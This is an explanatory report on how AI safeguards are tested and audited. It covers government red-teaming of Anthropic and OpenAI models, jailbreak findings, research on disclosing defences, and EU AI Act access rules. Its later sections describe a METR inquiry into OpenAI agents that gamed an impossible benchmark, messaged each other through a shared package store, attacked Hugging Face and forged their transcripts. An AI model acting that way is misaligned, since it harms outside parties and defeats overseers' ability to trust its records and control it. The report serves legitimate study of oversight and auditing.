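In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of how CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their safeguards. Both companies took part voluntarily and gave the testers much more access than ordinary users get.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers several versions of a model, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version, then check whether it still worked as safeguards were added. The unprotected version also gave them a standard for judging how harmful a partial answer was. Anthropic also supplied its detailed content rules, a record of known weaknesses and documents on the safeguards' architecture.

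Testers also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked. If a system blocks anything above 0.5, it refuses both an attempt that scores 0.95 and one that scores 0.55, but only a tester who sees the scores can tell that the second almost got through. One of the weaknesses the testers found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that single attack would not have stopped similar ones.

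OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar arrangements for the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could examine individual parts, which amounts to an ablation test on a commercial system.

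AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some concerned product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the moderation classifier alone could easily have missed these weaknesses, because a classifier cannot flag material that never reaches it.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, also shows why the parts of a system need to be tested together. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

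Anthropic concluded that deeper access lets testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. OpenAI concluded that it made testing more efficient and exposed failures that outsiders would have found much harder to reach. These are the companies' own accounts of tests on their own products. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the particulars. NIST, which houses CAISI, does the same.

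AISI has separately confirmed that its biosecurity tests with the two companies revealed dozens of weaknesses, which supports the claim that the tests were productive. But neither company describes a comparison with similar testers who had less access, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the access and how much from the testers' skill and the months they spent.

The extra access also changes what the result means, because OpenAI turned off account bans for AISI. OpenAI says that, towards the end of the work, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off many warnings and probably have been banned. AISI's successes therefore show that the classifiers could fail, but they do not measure an ordinary attacker's chance of success. To estimate that, an auditor would have to repeat the test with the bans in force.

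### Newer AISI results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found weaknesses in every system the institute had tested, but also found that some safeguards had become much harder to break. In tests on biological misuse, the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak differed about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time rose from minutes to several hours and that protection still varies across companies. A comparison of two models cannot establish a rate of progress, but a change this large is unlikely to be only luck.

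The tests of GPT-5.6 in 2026 were less encouraging. AISI could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and that these attacks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

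OpenAI ran its own automated search for attacks, using over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The best attack it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that attack succeeded on none. This shows that OpenAI fixed the weakness the attack had exploited, but AISI's findings show why an auditor should not treat the result as an estimate of how the system will fare against new attacks.

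An independent test from the same month had a more favourable result. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. A regulator would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol considerably safer after seeing only this test than after seeing only AISI's.

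Testing with fewer safeguards can also put outsiders at risk. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two while its cybersecurity classifiers were off. Those classifiers are meant to prevent misuse by people, so it is uncertain whether they would have stopped the agent.

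AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with staff or software monitoring the runs in real time and tighter limits on internet access.

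## Does telling others about a defence weaken it?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers unpublished details of their safeguards. The usual argument for secrecy is that attackers could use such details too. Publishing facts about a defence can help attackers, although in one large experiment on image classifiers it lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Telling an auditor in confidence helps attackers only if the information leaks, and an auditor who knows nothing about a defence may greatly underestimate how easily it breaks.

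### What attackers gain from knowing

Attackers who can neither query a model nor see its weights can still alter images to fool a model of their own, called a surrogate, and hope that these adversarial examples also fool the target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether such attackers benefit from knowing that the target has a defence. They ran nine attacks using 181 image classifiers, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. Each classifier worked on either CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet.

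Attackers usually did better when the surrogate matched the target in whether it was defended. The advantage was small against defended targets, where switching from an undefended to a defended surrogate raised the average share of misclassified images by at least 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet. Against undefended targets, an undefended surrogate beat a defended one by at least 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 points on ImageNet. So an attacker gains most from learning that a model has no defence, and the developer of such a model would do better to add one than to hide the fact that it has none.

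The averages include weak attacks that a competent attacker would not choose. VNI-FGSM, a many-step version of the pixel-shifting attack, was among the strongest. Defended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 12.3% of unaltered images, 15.7% of images altered by VNI-FGSM using an undefended surrogate, and 29.5% when the surrogate was defended. But against defended ImageNet models, two of the weakest attacks worked better with an undefended surrogate.

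### What secrecy is worth

These gaps overstate how much disclosure weakens a defence, because an attacker who hasn't been told about the defence can still guess that there is one. If most developers defend their models, a sensible attacker will use a defended surrogate anyway.

Fenaux and colleagues therefore compared two games. In the Nash game, the developer chooses between a defended and an undefended model while the attacker chooses a surrogate, and neither sees the other's choice. In the Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the developer's choice before picking a surrogate. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that the target misclassifies under VNI-FGSM. A higher share is better for the attacker and worse for the developer.

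| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

When the attacker sees whether the developer has defended the model, the error rate is 58.16% without the defence and 36.41% with it, so the developer chooses to defend.

When the choice is secret, the developer can do slightly better by being unpredictable. Let q be the probability that the developer uses the defended model. The attacker has no reason to prefer either surrogate when both produce the same expected error:

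$$58.16(1-q)+30.01q=34.84(1-q)+36.41q$$

This gives q ≈ 0.785, and the expected error is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. In this example, secrecy lowers the expected error by 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points.

Disclosure weakened the defence in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure did not weaken the defence on CIFAR-10 and weakened it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

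Even on ImageNet, the disadvantage of disclosure depends on how one counts errors. The table includes mistakes that models make without any attack, at rates of 24.2% for undefended models and 28.3% for defended ones. A secretive developer gains by sometimes using an undefended model because it is more accurate on ordinary images. If the table counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, and disclosure would bring no disadvantage. The published figures also show no disadvantage on either dataset when the attacker can choose among all nine attacks.

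How much an announcement hurts the developer also depends on the Stackelberg game's rule that the developer must commit to one model. If the developer instead announces that a defended model will handle 78.5% of images, chosen at random, the attacker still gets 36.07%, because knowing the percentage does not reveal which model will handle the next image. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives the general result that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, announcing the best random mixture neither helps nor hurts, provided the individual draws stay secret.

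Security programmes for Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals already assume that adversaries watch a randomised strategy before responding to it, as *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes. Randomness may also help defend classifiers. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that an optimal defence can require a random mixture of classifiers.

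Fenaux and colleagues treat their result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security, but the experiment is too narrow to establish one. The attacker learned only whether the model had a defence, and details of the design might help an attacker far more. The targets were image classifiers that the attacker could not query, whereas anyone with a chatbot account can try many requests and learn from the answers. The researchers leave other kinds of data and attack to future work. Their games also have only two players, so whatever the developer discloses reaches the attacker. Neither game includes an auditor who receives the same information in confidence.

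### The tradition against relying on secrecy

Security engineers have argued for more than a century that a defence should not depend on a secret design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Engineers criticise systems that break this rule as "security by obscurity".

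Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out how the system works. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, because it can give a false sense of security. They also argue that openness lets more people find and report flaws.

Until recently this view rested mostly on experience. Park and Park built a mathematical model of it in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026). The model includes honest hackers, who report flaws, and malicious ones, who exploit or sell them. In the model, only closed systems take effort to examine.

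Suppose a flaw is worth $2,000 to an honest researcher and $50,000 to a criminal. Each has a one-in-ten chance of finding it first, and studying the closed system costs each of them $1,000 in work. The criminal can expect to gain $4,000 by searching ($5,000 − $1,000), while the researcher can expect to lose $800 ($200 − $1,000). Only the criminal therefore looks for the flaw, whereas both would look if the system were open.

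Park and Park proved that malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one, provided that enough hackers are active and malicious ones tend to gain more from a flaw than honest ones do. The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and it doesn't cover what happens after a flaw is found. Who finds a flaw first matters less if developers are slow to repair the flaws that honest hackers report, and Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than people can fix them.

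Neither theory settles whether a developer should publish a defence, because each omits the effect the other describes. Fenaux and colleagues calculate what attackers gain from information, but nobody in their games finds or repairs a flaw. In Park and Park's model, openness makes searching easier for everyone but does not give attackers a better method.

### Which parts carry over to AI

The advice to assume that attackers know the design carries over well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers may not need a leak to learn about a safeguard, since *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes a way to identify from the outside which one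 a service uses. That paper also supports part of the case for secrecy, because it notes that attackers do better once they know which safeguard they face.

The case for publishing software flaws applies less well to AI, because it assumes that someone can repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Misuse of AI can exploit social habits that nobody can update in this way. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe's test for whether to publish AI research also works for safeguards. It depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway and whether defenders can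 use it to build a good fix.

Whether disclosure weakens a defence depends on the system. A company that runs its own chatbot can replace a classifier for every user at once, much like a software update, as Anthropic did within weeks of Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5. But blocking one jailbreak often leaves similar ones open, as the UK's AI Security Institute expected with GPT-5.6. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

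A threat model is easier to publish than a flaw. It specifies which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks it does not cover. Hall and colleagues argue that users need this information to decide where a system is safe enough to use. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that developers can safely release a threat model after removing private details, but concedes that an attacker might look for ways to violate the model's assumptions. Auditors can also test the claims in a published threat model.

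### Who receives the information

Much of the disagreement disappears once a developer can choose who learns about a defence. Hall and colleagues describe the security tradition as a way to decide what to disclose to whom. A researcher who finds a flaw often reports it privately and publishes it later, which gives the developer time to fix it.

The public can learn how a safeguard failed without receiving a working attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of tests for chatbot safeguards, recommends withholding exact prompts, reusable templates and attack code. Developers should learn the general cause of a failure but not see the test items, because they could train on those items without making the system more robust.

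Vetted researchers can receive more detail than the public. FAR.AI removed operational details of its successful jailbreaks from the public version of its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but offers the full version on request to government bodies, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. Such access could provide much of the benefit that Park and Park attribute to openness. In the example above, documents and tools that cut the cost of an honest researcher's work from $1,000 to $100 would turn the researcher's expected loss into an expected gain of $100, while the criminal, without this access, would still face the full cost.

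Auditors have the strongest claim to know how a defence works, because they cannot design an adaptive test without that knowledge. Fenaux and colleagues found that, on defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack built on an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points to the error rate, while the best built on a defended surrogate added 17.2. An auditor who could use only these attacks, and wrongly assumed that the model had no defence, would underestimate the damage by a factor of nearly four. The researchers also found that earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates.

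Telling auditors can also strengthen a defence, as the UK institute's reports to OpenAI did.

A regulator needs to know that the reported results are genuine, but may not need working attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends that testers store the configurations, outputs, scores and attack materials securely. Authorised auditors could then check a disputed result against the original evidence, so the regulator would not have to rely on the developer's word.

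### Which objections survive confidentiality

Disclosing a defence to an auditor who keeps the details private does not give attackers the information they would need to adapt to it, as publishing it might. Auditors can also withhold their tests from developers so that developers cannot train on them. Rivals might copy a published design, but when a developer shares it privately, confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law limit what the recipient may do with it.

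The risk of leaks remains, and it grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. This is a good reason to give a small audit team more detail than a large group of researchers. Secure sharing can lower these risks but not to zero.

Kerckhoffs's rule helps to judge how much harm a leak would do. A developer who argues that one leaked document would make a safeguard useless admits that the safeguard depends on secrecy. An employee or a thief could reveal the same document, so keeping it from auditors would not remove the danger and would leave the weakness unexamined. Developers can also limit the damage by relying on secrets that are easy to replace. They can change a random draw or a classifier's threshold in minutes, but may need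 months to redesign a safeguard.

Some information is harmful however well the developer designs the safeguard. If the record of a jailbreak contains instructions for making a weapon, updating the system doesn't make the instructions harmless, so the case for limiting the record to very few readers applies even to auditors.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to judge the auditor. An outsider can partly remedy this by checking the redactions. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, read both the full and the redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists one item in its contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers at least know that something is missing.

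Reviewers who see confidential material can still criticise a report publicly. METR used non-public information to review the "Risks from automated R&D" section of that report (2026), and said publicly that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

But reviewers who depend on a company's cooperation may hold back information or criticism. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. The companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected these terms and some of its judgements. It also left out some unflattering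 claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Giving someone other than the company's managers a say in the choice of reviewer could reduce this dependence. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic still selects the reviewer, though the trust can reject its choice.

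## What can regulators see, and what happens when they cannot see enough?

Outside reviewers invited by a company see what the company agrees to show them. By contrast, the EU's AI Act entitles regulators to the documents and data behind a high-risk system and, as a last resort, its source code. But regulators must start with the developer's own records, which can look convincing even when a defence is weak. The Act's duties on high-risk systems also do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated on terms they had agreed with OpenAI.

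### What the Act demands of a high-risk system

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those built into products such as medical devices. Article 15 of the Act requires them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Other articles require technical documentation, automatic logs and enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output.

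The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do. As Nolte and colleagues read Article 15, robustness covers unintended errors and faults, while resistance to attack counts as cybersecurity. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against unintended faults but only "resilient" against attacks, perhaps because developers have less control over attackers. The developer need not remove every risk in either case. The required level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the developer must balance the Act's requirements appropriately. A developer could therefore cite transparency to justify a weaker safeguard, or security to justify a poorer explanation.

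The models behind chatbots come under separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must protect them against attack and document adversarial tests. Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make these models robust against ordinary disturbances such as noisy data.

Developers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary and disturbed inputs, and count a smaller drop as greater robustness. The Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the developer, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than another. Suppose a diagnostic model reads 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a disease. It finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 10 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 98%. After the hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the model finds only 10 of the 50 and still flags 10 healthy patients. Its accuracy falls by three points,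 to 95%, but the share of sick patients it finds falls from 80% to 20%. If the developer truthfully reported only the accuracy, the regulator would think the system robust.

Because the Act regulates whole systems, including their sensors, databases and filters, Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring assessors to evaluate each component separately and derive the whole system's performance from the results. A regulator would then know what each safeguard contributes, but not whether the same attacks defeat several at once. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions can depend on one another and recommend a formal description of how to evaluate the entire system. The problem will come up often, because the Act names backup systems as a way to achieve robustness. A regulator who accepts component results should still ask for tests of the complete system.

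### Article 74, step by step

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in the EU, will enforce most of these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, an online copy of the provision, sets out what they may see and in what order:

1. The developer gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as the authority's task requires. The authority may work remotely, subject to security safeguards.
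2. The authority tests or audits the system using this material.
3. The authority may then make a reasoned request for the source code. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted the checks based on the developer's data and documentation or found them insufficient.

The "or" in the third step means that an authority that can explain why the existing evidence is inadequate does not have to run every conceivable test first. Authorities also keep their powers under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which include buying product samples and reverse-engineering them.

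This order is sensible for most products because it exposes fewer secrets and good documents are often enough. It works less well when a defence distorts the test results. Suppose a company sells lenders a system that reads scanned payslips, and protects it with defensive distillation. The company reports that a standard attack succeeds on 0.45% of images, the figure Papernot and colleagues obtained for handwritten digits. The authority repeats the test on the company's data and gets the same result. It has no obvious reason to call the evidence insufficient, but the defence has only masked the gradients, and a better attack would almost always succeed.

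An authority that knows about gradient masking could argue that a robustness report without a well-designed adaptive test is insufficient on its own. It could also use the training data, which it can already see in full, to train an ordinary, undefended network, build adversarial examples on that network and submit them to a sample of the product. Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks with examples transferred in this way. If the altered payslips got through, the authority would have evidence against the system and a strong case for seeing the code.

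Source code might not show a regulator enough about how a network behaves. It describes how the developer built and trained the network, but the behaviour depends on the network's weights, which Article 74 does not mention. Source code is more useful for a system with many safeguards, because it can show which filter reads which text and how the system combines the filters' scores. Article 74 also does not mention versions of a system with safeguards switched off, which Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers voluntarily. For a distilled model, the training data would include the teacher model's answers but not the teacher model itself.

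Article 78 requires an authority to keep what it obtains confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Developers often cite such secrets when they resist scrutiny. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists trade secrecy and privacy among their reasons, and notes that people can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through ordinary queries. These reasons are much weaker against an authority that the law already binds to secrecy. But because of that secrecy, a rejected loan applicant may learn that an authority examined the system and still be unable to see the evidence.

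### Later duties and wider powers

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU's high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for credit or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. Until those dates, authorities cannot enforce Article 15 against high-risk systems.

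The regulation also simplifies documentation for smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This helps firms with few lawyers and engineers, but authorities begin their inspections with the documentation. Shorter documentation may contain fewer signs of problems, though an authority could also more easily show that it is insufficient.

The same regulation gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now has sole responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and for systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it can compel information, carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues.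 Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* points out that developers must report serious incidents in high-risk systems of this kind directly to the AI Office.

For general-purpose models, the AI Office begins by requesting information and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests, which the office sent in August 2026. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. A developer risks a fine for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That threat should deter lying, but a developer who trusts a faulty robustness test can still report the result in good faith.

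### What bank supervisors can check without an explanation

Under Article 74, when a bank uses a high-risk AI system to provide financial services, the financial supervisor that already oversees the bank normally becomes the market surveillance authority as well. Authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's joint system should also report relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

Bank supervisors have dealt with complicated models for decades. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance telling banks to have their models challenged by competent people who had not built them and had enough influence to force changes. These reviewers were to examine a model's design, monitor its use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

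Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal problems even when nobody can explain the model. If a model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 350 borrowers default, the reviewer knows something is wrong. The cause might be a recession, but the bank still has to look for it.

The method is less useful for judging a defence against attack. An application with a forged payslip that deceives the system looks like any other successful application until the borrower defaults, and perhaps afterwards too. Attackers also change their tactics, so a year without known fraud does not show how well the system will resist new ones. Supervisors can apply the practice of independent challenge to hardened systems, but the review teams need people who can design attacks.

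### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. An estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

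These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training and what fixes the company planned. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, which left out a later stage when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

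The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and their findings changed as they received more records.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Main types of message identified; most of the relevant activity still missing |
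| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Joint projects reconstructed; forged records discovered |

The researchers found the gap in the records by sampling. During the second visit, they sampled 15 messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found the agents for only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the researchers had a much larger set of transcripts and sampled 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

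One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The check cannot reveal agents that never used the main message board. A regulator could adapt it to other cases where there are two records of the same events, so that an investigator can use one to test whether the developer's selection from the other is complete.

### Which limits came from complexity, and which from restricted access?

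Even if OpenAI had opened every file on the first day, some of the difficulty would have remained, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300 transcripts, which is more than 30 working years.

The researchers therefore left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose.

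The records were also unreliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries. The forgeries the researchers found were all small, obvious tests, but a more skilful one would have been harder to detect. Resets of the agents' computing environments had also erased a few percent of the activity.

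Restricted access imposed other limits. The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the participating agents. Running it would have let them repeat the exercise with only solvable tasks, or with a clear warning against outside attacks, and measure how often the agents still misbehaved. They could not measure this from the transcripts, which record what the agents did in only one set of circumstances. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and had closed it to its own researchers as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

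METR did not check an important claim about OpenAI's defences because testing it was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI maintains in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched off some safeguards for the benchmark. METR thought it likely that the cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

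OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's account. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and withheld details of the resets as intellectual property. METR said that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The redactions therefore harmed the investigation less than the missing model and the narrow scope did, but they leave other experts with less to check.

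The shortage of transcripts had more than one cause. After the first visit, METR proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantially longer, so the second visit went ahead with the existing set. OpenAI was also still investigating the incident at the time. A regulator with the power to compel documents would have faced some of the same delay, because the company would still have needed time to assemble a complete record.

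The complexity came mostly from the number of agents, the length of their work and the channels they improvised, and little of it came from hardening. But two security measures did obstruct the inquiry. One was the encryption of the main model. The other was the set of cybersecurity classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, which interfered when the researchers used the model to analyse the attack, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking. Both obstacles could be removed by granting permission, and OpenAI removed the second by supplying a version without the classifiers, which METR called crucial to its work.

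### What reached the regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests, told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later found the information they had volunteered inadequate and asked for more, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews.

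In November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

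Regulators in Brussels cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding information or does not have it. A fine may help in the first case, but in the second a regulator gains more by requiring better logs before the next incident. Records outside the developer's control can also help. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which a regulator could compare with OpenAI's account.

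The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some legal experts think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the AI Office has the least authority over the stage when developers run their newest models, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

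The Commission might open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

California, where both companies have their headquarters, had even less right to an account of the breach. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during an evaluation, so the developer did not have to report it. The narrow definition saves officials from handling many minor reports, but it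 also means that a developer may not have to tell the state when hundreds of its agents attack another company.

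## How much access does an audit need?

The access an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor can usually tell from a model's answers alone whether it approves one group of people more often than another, provided the developer allows enough queries. Seeing inside the model helps much more with catching a lie or a falsified answer, though a little of this access sometimes provides most of the benefit. The main experiments on access did not compare the same system with and without hardening, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether hardening increases the access an auditor needs.

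### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can audit an AI system rigorously only by querying it. A chatbot accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A harmful answer proves that a fault exists, but no number of harmless answers can rule one out. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

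White-box access lets the auditor use gradients to search for faults. Many black-box attacks are slower substitutes that estimate the gradient from many queries or are built on another model. The auditor can also change the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with prompts. Fine-tuning the model on a few harmful examples can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed.

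Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. To test whether a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users, Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If this is impossible, the chatbot probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot adapt to them. But the classifier may fail only because it is too weak. Even if it succeeds, this is little evidence that the chatbot adapts its answers, since a model can represent a user's politics without using them to do so.

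Google took a different view in 2021 when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for source code, but it does not extend to weights and activations.

An auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can, so extra access cannot make the best possible audit worse. In practice it can make a particular audit worse, as happened in *AuditBench* when white-box tools produced false leads. This argument doesn't show how much extra access improves an audit, or whether a black-box auditor could do as well by asking more questions.

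### Estimating a fairness gap

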